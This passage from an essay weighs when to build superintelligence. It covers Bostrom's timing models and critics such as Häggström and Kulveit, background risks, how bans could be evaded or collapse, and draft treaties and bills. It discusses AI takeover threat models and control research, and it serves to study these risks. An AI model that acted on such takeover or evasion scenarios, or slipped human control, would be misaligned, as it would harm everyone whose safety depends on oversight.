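This view doesn't justify waiting forever, because the background risk still matters. At 0.2% a year, the chance of losing everything within thirty years is almost 6%, and research during that time has to reduce the risk of building superintelligence by enough to compensate. But the deaths of 1.9 billion people from ordinary causes over those thirty years make almost no difference to the calculation. Anyone who finds that morally unacceptable has a reason to look for a different view.

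### Surgery for a fatal condition

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom takes up the person-affecting view and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Building superintelligence is like surgery that might kill the patient at once, but without surgery the patient will die within months. Waiting for a better surgeon may make sense, as long as the wait isn't too long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because a person who refuses to play roulette is in no danger.

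His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let doctors hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, which is normal for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the attempt has a chance x of killing everyone, building now raises life expectancy when

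(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

Once waiting is allowed, the tolerable risk is much lower. Bostrom's next model has the same structure as the stopping rule, except that each person's own chance of dying takes the place of the background risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 the rate afterwards, and k the speed at which research reduces the build risk. People should go ahead once that risk has fallen to

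(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their annual risk of death, m0, is 2.5%. If research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, that risk falls at a continuous rate, k, of about 10.5%, and people should build superintelligence when the risk is down to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, reaching that level takes eight months.

Impatience shortened the wait under the stopping rule, but it usually lengthens the wait in Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom counts the years people would live anyway, which the stopping rule left out, and impatience reduces their value less because they come first. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth 32.6 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth 18.2. The highest risk worth taking to build superintelligence now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. Impatience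 can still shorten the wait if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, because people want the better life to start sooner.

Bostrom also allows for people caring less about their thousandth year than about their fortieth. As he points out, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying instantly. The table gives some of his results. Each column keeps the assumptions of those to its left.

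| Starting risk, and how much of it research removes each year | All years count equally | 3% yearly discount | Later life twice as good | Extra years matter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Build at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | Build at once | 29 years | Build at once | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
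| 95%, none | Build at once | Never | Never | Never |

The waits are long when the starting risk is high and research is slow. The results for very slow research also vary widely between columns, so anyone who quotes a single figure from the paper should state the assumptions behind it.

### Priority to the worse off

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this extra weight makes the best wait even shorter. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the attempt fails, and the old and ill can't wait for better odds. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

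Bostrom considers an opposite view, that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, a failed attempt would take from the young the years that matter most, so the best wait would be significantly longer. He suspects that much of the idea's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that old age now brings, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would value each of another thousand years nearly as much.

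Bostrom judges who is badly off by the lives people would have without superintelligence. But if an attempt to build it failed, the people with the shortest lives would be the children it killed. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off could therefore conclude, contrary to Bostrom, that it is better to wait longer.

He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive during that pause. He offers this advice as a summary of the models and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

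Bostrom leaves out the impersonal view and questions he calls arcane, such as whether digital minds matter morally. He says in a note to the online version that he originally meant to cover the impersonal view too, but might never get round to it. Some readers objected that he ignores outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

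### What a delay costs at the real death rate

The models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, because so many people are young. Few of the people alive today will die in the next ten years, even though the average person may well have 40 years left.

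If the death rate is 0.75% and all years count equally, people in the case in the table's first row should wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and build at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

The stopping-rule example started with a build risk of 30%, research that removed 5% of the remaining risk each year, and a background risk of 0.2% a year. The best wait was 41 years. Including ordinary deaths at the real rate cuts it to about 13 years, or slightly less allowing for ageing. Using Bostrom's rate instead cuts it to zero. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to wait for decades or build at once, depending on whose deaths they count and how they model them.

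On these figures, people alive today have good reason to want a wait of a decade or so, but not one that lasts a generation. At the current rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in thirty years, including most people now over sixty. Nearly all of those who would die are alive today. They would have shared the burden of waiting, but only the survivors and later generations would get the safer attempt.

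Fewer people would die waiting if medicine improved without superintelligence. If Aguirre's AI tools halved the death rate, for instance, the best wait in this example would rise from 13 years to about 21. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer delay. In his example, if age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, people would face no more risk of death during fifty years of safety research than they now face in a wait of less than ten years.

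### Why the two papers agree

Bostrom had already described the person-affecting case at the end of the 2003 paper. He wrote that someone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who might ever live should always choose safety over speed. He argued that speed should matter more to someone who cares about existing people, because they have to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper works out that second case in detail.

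The papers give different answers because they address different questions, and neither specifies how much weight each view should have. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", where a person's moral views each have some influence on the decision.

Even a little concern for later generations can add years to the wait people would choose. One reader reran Bostrom's first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the case where the original wait was eight months, these people would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of AI killing everyone would fall from 19% to about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case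 Bostrom listed for that model.

### Killing most people so that a few can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk figure stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. Suppose somebody could give 3% of humanity 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97% today. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the simplest calculation this would be worth doing, but almost everyone would find it horrifying. A 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably even worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have descendants.

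He replies that the calculation shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the smaller value of a person's later centuries, which his other models partly account for. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting a technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people also object to a lottery because it leaves the winners and losers so unequal.

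The first reply is fair, but the later models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Building at a 19% risk leads to as many expected deaths as killing about 1.5 billion people. The second reply works best for a bystander who fails to stop the technology. A developer who launches a system knowing the risk does more than let something happen. A surgeon also knowingly risks killing a patient but, unlike the developer, asks for the patient's consent first.

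### What people want besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live and ignores much else they care about. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Some also want to live in a world they understand. These are wishes of people alive now, so counting them does not require an impersonal view.

Bostrom answered that he had considered concern for family. He expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because wanting one's children to be safe is a reason to wait longer and wanting one's parents to survive is a reason to hurry. He said that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, and that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better.

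Leaving out existing people's wish for the world to continue is hard to justify in a paper about their interests. If many of them would sacrifice part of their own lives so that humanity could go on, a calculation that ignores this gives the wrong answer even for them. The strength of the wish matters a great deal. A critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now and leave large debts to later generations. Another participant quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the plainest way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. The same researchers found much more concern when they asked people to think about the long-term future. This suggests that the wish is real but easy to overlook, but nobody has measured its strength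 well enough to give it a number.

The harshest criticism comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead!* accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey argument. Bostrom could promote the bold claim that people should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a view he needn't hold. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis now and leave the other half for a future that may never come. He fears that politicians, or AI executives such as Amodei, will take the published half as encouragement.

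Kulveit had expected people to misuse the paper in this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. But he defended the method, saying that several of his earlier papers focused mostly on the impersonal view and that philosophers often study one view at a time. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but some sentences in the paper go further than the method allows. For example, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if nobody but existing people matters.

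Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the models. He guesses that they would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to a thousand. But his most striking example, building at once despite a 95% risk, comes from models with little or no discounting and no progress in safety research. With a 3% discount and no improvement in the quality of life, Bostrom's own answer is never to build at that risk.

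Häggström's strongest point is that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, though he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom told Kulveit that the patient in the surgery comparison would presumably make the final decision, and that setting out the tradeoffs first can still help. But if the patient decides, the comparison can't justify a company building superintelligence without people's consent.

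### Other hopes for the dying

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that humanity must either build superintelligence now or lose its benefits forever. They say medical research can continue without superintelligence, and AI systems built for narrow purposes can speed it up. They also recommend brain preservation, which means storing a person's brain after death until doctors can repair and revive it. They argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain, so even someone who cares only about personal survival would have better odds with preservation than with a rogue superintelligence. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

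Whether preservation is a better bet than building now depends on the build risk. In the earlier example, building at once gives a 70% chance of success, and waiting 41 years gives 89%. A person who would die during the wait should prefer preservation only if there is at least a 79% chance that it works and that later people bother to revive them. If the build risk today were 95%, a chance of about 6% would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rushed attempt is almost certain to kill everyone, so for them even a very unreliable method of preservation is the better bet. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate has much less reason to prefer preservation.

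Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve brains well enough for later revival, and may have done so for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, and he expects the social obstacles to remain large. Unless many more people sign up, preservation could help a few who plan ahead, while nearly all of the 1.9 billion deaths in a thirty-year wait would still be final. Treatments that delay ageing would be far more popular, but progress has been slow, and they might be too expensive for most of the world.

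### If AI successors inherited the future

The impersonal case for delay assumes that a failed attempt would destroy nearly all future value. But unlike a large asteroid, an AI that took over the world could go on to build its own civilisation, whose members might be conscious and live good lives. Utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and are supposed to count it equally whoever has it. Some critics therefore argue that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, and that a consistent utilitarian might have little reason to mind AIs replacing humans. Every generation dies and leaves the world to others, they say, and it isn't obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones. These critics still regard the deaths of everyone alive at the time as a disaster. But people alive now also lose from delay, so on this argument the decision depends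 mainly on existing people's interests, which often favour speed.

If the argument is right, it weakens the impersonal case, but by less than it might seem. Avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would justify a delay of about five million years, instead of ten million, if an AI civilisation were worth half as much as a human one. A thirty-year delay that removed one percentage point of risk would stop being worthwhile only if the AI civilisation were worth at least 99.9997% as much. The critics therefore have to claim that AI successors would have practically the same expected value as a human civilisation, or more, rather than just some value.

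They do say something close to this, arguing that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse, so there is no reason to assume either. But not knowing which future would be better doesn't make the two equally good on average. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and if they can't, a universe full of them might contain no wellbeing. Many researchers think consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than what it is made of, which would make conscious AI more likely. Even then, a conscious AI could be miserable, or could create other minds and treat them badly.

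Other people reply that they judge the future by whether it contains things they care about, such as friendship and art, rather than by total wellbeing. Each generation passes on much of what it cares about through shared biology and culture, but an AI that had escaped its makers' control would be much less likely to care about the same things. Critics answer that AI systems wouldn't be entirely alien, because developers train them on human writing. That is true of today's models, but if a particular system killed or overpowered everyone who stood in its way, that would be a reason to expect it to treat other minds badly too.

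A later generation that kept control could also choose to create AI minds, if it concluded that they would be conscious and have good lives. It could decide what they would be like and how to share the future with them. After an AI takeover, people would have no say in either. So someone who thinks AI successors could be as valuable as humans can still prefer to wait until people know enough to create them on purpose.

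## How the choice could be lost during the wait

Premise 2, that waiting keeps the choice open, is true only if a later generation exists, nobody has built superintelligence before then, and people still know how to build it. A ban can't guarantee any of these conditions.

### Dangers that build up and dangers met once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A planet with no defence against asteroids, for example, runs a small risk of an impact every year. A step risk comes from going through a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and delaying the transition doesn't in itself increase the risk.

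In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses this distinction to ask when superintelligence should arrive. He guesses that one built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. But he expects an aligned superintelligence to remove most other dangers, so each year of delay exposes people to those dangers for another year. On these estimates, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if the other dangers add less than one percentage point.

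McAleese says that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. That is a rough guide at best because, as in the stopping rule, the decision also depends on how fast research reduces the AI risk.

### Natural disasters, war and disease

Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risk of losing the choice. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the yearly chance of natural extinction. If that chance were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two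 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, however dangerous their world was, so it may understate the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that lived long enough to do science would mostly have got there unusually fast, so their history would be shorter than ours. In the simplest model of this bias, correcting for it raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger if becoming a scientific species took a long and nearly fixed time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

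Even at 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk of human extinction from natural causes during a three-hundred-year wait would be only about a third of a percent. This calculation doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because our distant ancestors never faced them.

People have to rely on judgement to estimate these risks. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) for the chance of extinction by 2100. The table converts Ord's estimates and the forecasters' median estimates into yearly rates.

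| Cause | Ord | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 0.0001% | 0.013% |

Ord also counts disasters from which civilisation never recovers, but that probably explains only part of the gap between the pandemic estimates, which differ by a factor of more than 250. The estimates are informed guesses about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record.

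Ord adds a chance of 1 in 30 per century for man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. His figures for everything except AI, including climate change, come to about 0.09% a year. In the earlier worked example, a thirty-year wait stops being worthwhile at 0.38% a year, which is well above Ord's total. The limit for a three-hundred-year wait is about 0.04%, which is less than half of his total. Someone who accepts Ord's figures can therefore wait one generation, but shouldn't plan to wait ten generations unless people find ways to make the world safer.

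McAleese reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He classes war and environmental damage as state risks. Together with natural disasters, they add only about 0.003% risk a year, which on its own would allow a delay of a thousand years. He classes engineered pandemics and the other new technologies as step risks, which total about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% estimate for AI.

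If those are steps, it matters whether they come before or after superintelligence. Suppose that people who wait must first get through a step with an 8% risk. Building at once at a 30% risk gives a 70% chance of success, so waiting gives a better chance only if research meanwhile brings the build risk below 24%. Some people therefore want superintelligence sooner, since it could then help with the other steps. McAleese points out that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Governments could then delay superintelligence without facing the other steps first.

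Engineered disease doesn't fit either category well. The spread of the technique for making it is a transition, but anyone who has learned the technique could use it in any later year, so the total risk would keep growing during a long wait, even after the transition was over.

### What weaker AI does to the other dangers

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed these risks almost four years after his book came out, without giving new numbers. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen because emissions are not following the worst path scientists had considered, and the estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide has narrowed, which makes extreme warming less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen because of the war in Ukraine, the likely growth of arsenals, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. When he wrote the book, he knew of no scientific explanation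 of how a war fought with the arsenals of the time could kill everyone, but this reassures him less if arsenals are about to grow.

He sees changes in both directions on pandemics. Scientists developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. Metagenomic sequencing can identify all the genetic material in a sample, so health officials could detect an unknown virus in wastewater before anyone had symptoms. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. None of this requires superintelligence, and AI tools might speed up some of it.

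AI also makes it easier to cause a pandemic. Ord notes that very few people want to release a catastrophic disease, but that as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. Language models increase the number who are able to, because people can use them to learn skills that once took years in a laboratory.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which tests suggested one model could already do. It fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

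An epidemic of that size would fall far short of causing human extinction. But if AI raised Ord's figure for engineered pandemics in the same proportion, his total background risk would rise from 0.09% to about 0.23% a year. That would shorten the best wait from 57 years to 38, using the build risk and speed of research from the main stopping-rule example. AI tools that eliminated engineered pandemics would lower the total by only 0.03 percentage points, so on these figures weaker AI could raise the background risk more than it could lower it.

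A ban on superintelligence would leave the models that create this danger in use. If the wait lasts a few decades, the dangers from war and disease are a reason to screen DNA orders and clean the air, since those measures are cheap. They are a reason to build sooner only if the wait will last for centuries or research on control has stalled, because over a few decades they add less risk than that research could remove.

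### Limits on computing power wear away

The second way to lose the choice is for someone to build superintelligence despite the ban. Most proposals try to prevent this by limiting computing power, but such limits could weaken as hardware and algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that hardware improvements had cut the cost of achieving the same performance by about 30% a year. In image recognition, better algorithms had also cut the computation required by a factor of 2.5 each year.

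If the second trend held for AI in general, a system that needs 10^27 operations today (Aguirre's proposed cap) would need about 10^23 ten years later, so regulators would have to lower the cap ten-thousandfold to keep up. If both trends held, a training run that now costs a billion dollars would cost about $3,000 after ten years. Inspectors can watch every data centre in the world, but too many people could afford a $3,000 training run for inspectors to watch them all.

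The trends would probably slow under a ban, because companies would have less reason to pay for the research behind them. Many new algorithms also help only at large scale. If governments stopped chips from getting cheaper, and algorithms cut the computation needed by only 20% a year, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 31 years instead of the five to six it would take at the old rates. Governments could enforce the ban for fifteen years under those conditions, but not for centuries.

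One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China, wanted to control ideas as well as chips. The reader proposed requiring security clearances for researchers and making it a crime to publish an important advance, as it already is for some military radar technology. A member of the project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI and the case for any system's safety. Another commenter pointed out that if the two governments shared an extremely efficient algorithm in secret, either could run it without the other knowing. Fewer people could build superintelligence than if the algorithm were published, which would let almost anybody do so, but the ban would depend on both governments being too frightened of the result to try.

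Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to get round any ban eventually. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that a permanent ban would require draconian control of what people think and do. They wouldn't want a permanent ban even without such control, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

### Building in secret

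Governments have cheated on bans before. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspectors, and such a programme can operate in buildings that look like ordinary drug factories.

Advanced chips are much easier to find, because few companies make them and large data centres use as much electricity as a city. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on parts of the project's plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would trace existing chips through sales records, move them to sites that both could inspect, and place their own auditors in the factories. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. In their introduction to an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first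 inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Alexander, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. This is one reason he wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still substantially uncertain.

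In an online discussion, one of them put the chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts by 2040 without being detected at around 10%. The deal in the plan starts in about 2030, so this is roughly 1% a year. Such a system would still fall short of superintelligence, and its owners might keep control of it. If half of these projects ended in irreversible loss, the background risk from this source would be 0.5% a year, more than five times Ord's figure for everything except AI. At that rate, the earlier worked example would justify a wait of at most about 23 years.

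The plan lets supervised companies keep improving their AI systems until the mid-2030s, then pauses development at about the level of the best human experts. A secret project with few chips would therefore be far behind the legal ones. Under a complete freeze, the legal systems would stay where they were and a secret project would eventually overtake them. Cheats would have more to gain, so a freeze needs stricter inspection than a slowdown.

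### When an agreement collapses

Even an agreement that nobody cheats on can end. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023. That treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The author who gave the 10% figure for a secret project thought there was about a 50% chance that the AI deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040.

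The collapse of a deferral doesn't in itself destroy anything. If the alternative to deferral was the race already under way, a collapse returns people to that race, but they have gained the years in between and anything they learned about control. Whether the wait made things worse depends on how the resumed race compares with the one that would have happened without the wait.

McAleese gives reasons to expect the resumed race to be more dangerous. If chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while nobody may use them for large training runs, many more organisations can afford to build superintelligence once the ban ends. This is called a hardware overhang. Small teams might have no safety staff, regulators would find them harder to watch, and getting them all to cooperate would be harder. Developers could also jump straight to much larger systems, skipping the intermediate ones whose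 failures might have taught them something.

Ten years of research that removed 5% of the remaining risk from building superintelligent AI each year would leave about 61% of it. If the agreement to wait then collapsed, the conditions of the resumed race would have to multiply the risk by about 1.65 to cancel that improvement. If research removed only 1% a year, an increase of about 11% would be enough. An agreement that collapses has therefore probably still done some good if the research was productive, but it could easily have done harm if the decade was idle.

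Suppose the resumed race would, on balance, be five percentage points more dangerous than the original. A 50% chance that the ban collapses within ten years then adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, nearly three times what Ord's other dangers add over the same period. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting the production of advanced chips as well as their use. A sudden end to the ban would also be less dangerous if companies had to keep safety teams and inspectors throughout it.

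The prospect of the ban collapsing can also be a reason to build earlier. In the main stopping-rule example, the build risk falls from 30% to 14% in fifteen years, and people should still wait much longer. But if they knew that the ban would fail the following year, and that the first builder after that would ignore most of what researchers had learned, a careful attempt at 14% risk would be better than a careless one at 30%. However, officials who want to build will always be able to argue that the ban is about to fail, and a false alarm would lead them to take a risk they could have kept reducing.

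### Forgetting how to build it

Third, later generations could lose the ability to build superintelligent AI. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the ability to build atomic bombs could be lost. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and found that much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. For example, designers had to judge whether a computer model that left out part of the physics was still reliable for a particular bomb.

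MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew evidence from the Soviet and British bomb programs. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. Both countries still took longer to build a bomb than Los Alamos had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing.

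The word "limited" is important because both countries did succeed. The United States later had to recover a lost skill when it refurbished an old warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. The problem delayed the programme by at least a year and cost $69 million, but engineers solved it after discovering that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised.

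A long ban would probably affect AI in the same way. Much of the theory is in published papers, and people can copy software perfectly, but making the chips depends more on practice. Aguirre notes that only one company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, although many others have tried, and that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. If a ban or a war closed those companies for forty years, a later generation that wanted superintelligence might need decades and a lot of money to recreate them. Unlike the original inventors, though, that generation would know that it could be done and roughly how.

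Losing the skill therefore delays the choice but does not, by itself, end it. The delay matters a great deal on a person-affecting view but very little on an impersonal one, as long as people eventually recover the skill and the background risk stays low until then.

### When a setback becomes final

A much larger setback could destroy the economy that supports this knowledge and still be far from causing extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. In Karger and colleagues' study, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over fifty times the chance that it would kill everyone.

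Nobody knows whether survivors of a war that killed most people would rebuild an industrial society. They would have libraries and scrap metal, but much of the easily extracted coal and oil is gone. If they never rebuilt, the choice would be lost just as if everyone had died. If rebuilding took five hundred years, their descendants would get the choice back, but the treaty and its inspectors would be long gone, and people might not remember why their ancestors had feared superintelligent AI.

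A more immediate danger is that some knowledge survives while other knowledge is lost. A saved model is a file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without understanding how its makers trained it. The file doesn't contain the judgement of the people who kept the model under control. If a ban or a disaster scattered the researchers but left the models and some of the chips, a later generation could recover the ability to build long before it recovered the ability to control what it built. To guard against this, governments could pay people to keep practising control research on permitted models throughout the wait, and to train their successors by working alongside them. Hurrying to build now wouldn't be a sensible alternative, because researchers don't yet have the knowledge they might later lose.

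## How a ban could end, and whether it would

A ban meant to be temporary needs a way to end. Without one, later generations might never get the choice that the ban was supposed to keep for them, even if they survived the wait, stopped all cheating and preserved the necessary skills.

### Who would lift the ban, and on what evidence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). These are minimum conditions, so a government that had met both could still keep the ban without contradicting the Statement. The signatories did not specify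 who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support counts as "strong".

This vagueness probably made it easier to gather signatures from people who disagree about whether the ban should ever end. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, and wrote about how to advance safely towards superintelligence, which he thinks requires systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. He would therefore end the ban once researchers knew how to build such systems. The actor Stephen Fry also signed, but he thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could not understand or control, so he would presumably never end the ban. The two can campaign together until somebody claims to have met the conditions for lifting it.

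MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is far more precise about starting a ban than about ending it. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. These restrictions would last as long as it takes to solve what Scher and colleagues call "critical alignment challenges", potentially for decades.

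An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have a say over changes, so that the council can respond quickly. It would need to lower thresholds quickly because better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold too high. But the council could raise thresholds just as quickly, so if both governments wanted superintelligence, they could end the ban without persuading anybody else.

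*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has a timetable. The United States and China would set a shared limit on how capable AI may be, verify that both were keeping to it, and raise it together. Research would stay open, and the two countries would keep their computing power in a form they could destroy if the deal failed. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

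When the ceiling stopped rising in the mid-2030s, people would keep huge numbers of genius-level systems in secure data centres and have them work on alignment. Once people were very certain that the systems were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments would keep making everyday policy.

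In the plan's story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander explains that the quick timing is only for narrative flow, and that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. So humans would judge whether the human-level systems were safe, but they would rely heavily on those systems to judge whether superintelligence was. If humans misjudged the human-level systems, they would probably misjudge superintelligence too.

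### Two bills with no exit condition

Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence outright. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted, on 8 September. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, calls it the first such bill in the world. He argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

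ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately develops such a system, or recklessly risks doing so, could go to prison for life. Good intentions would be no defence. Control methods would not make the system legal either, because an aligned superintelligence would still be able to overpower the police and so would still meet the definition.

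The draft gives the ban no expiry date, no scheduled review and no condition for lifting it. It does put time limits on lesser powers. An emergency order to stop using a dangerous system lapses after six months unless the Home Secretary renews it and gives Parliament the reasons. The Home Secretary must also reconsider the evidence behind developers' required safety precautions at least every six months.

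The ban could even block some of the research that would show when to lift it. The draft makes it a crime to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research unless a person approves each important stage in advance, and the penalty is again up to life in prison. In Chen and colleagues' August experiment, agents devised and tested training methods by themselves for up to 48 hours, so repeating it in Britain would probably be illegal. After a conviction, the court would have to order the models and research records involved to be destroyed unless investigators needed them, even though later researchers might have learned a lot from the records.

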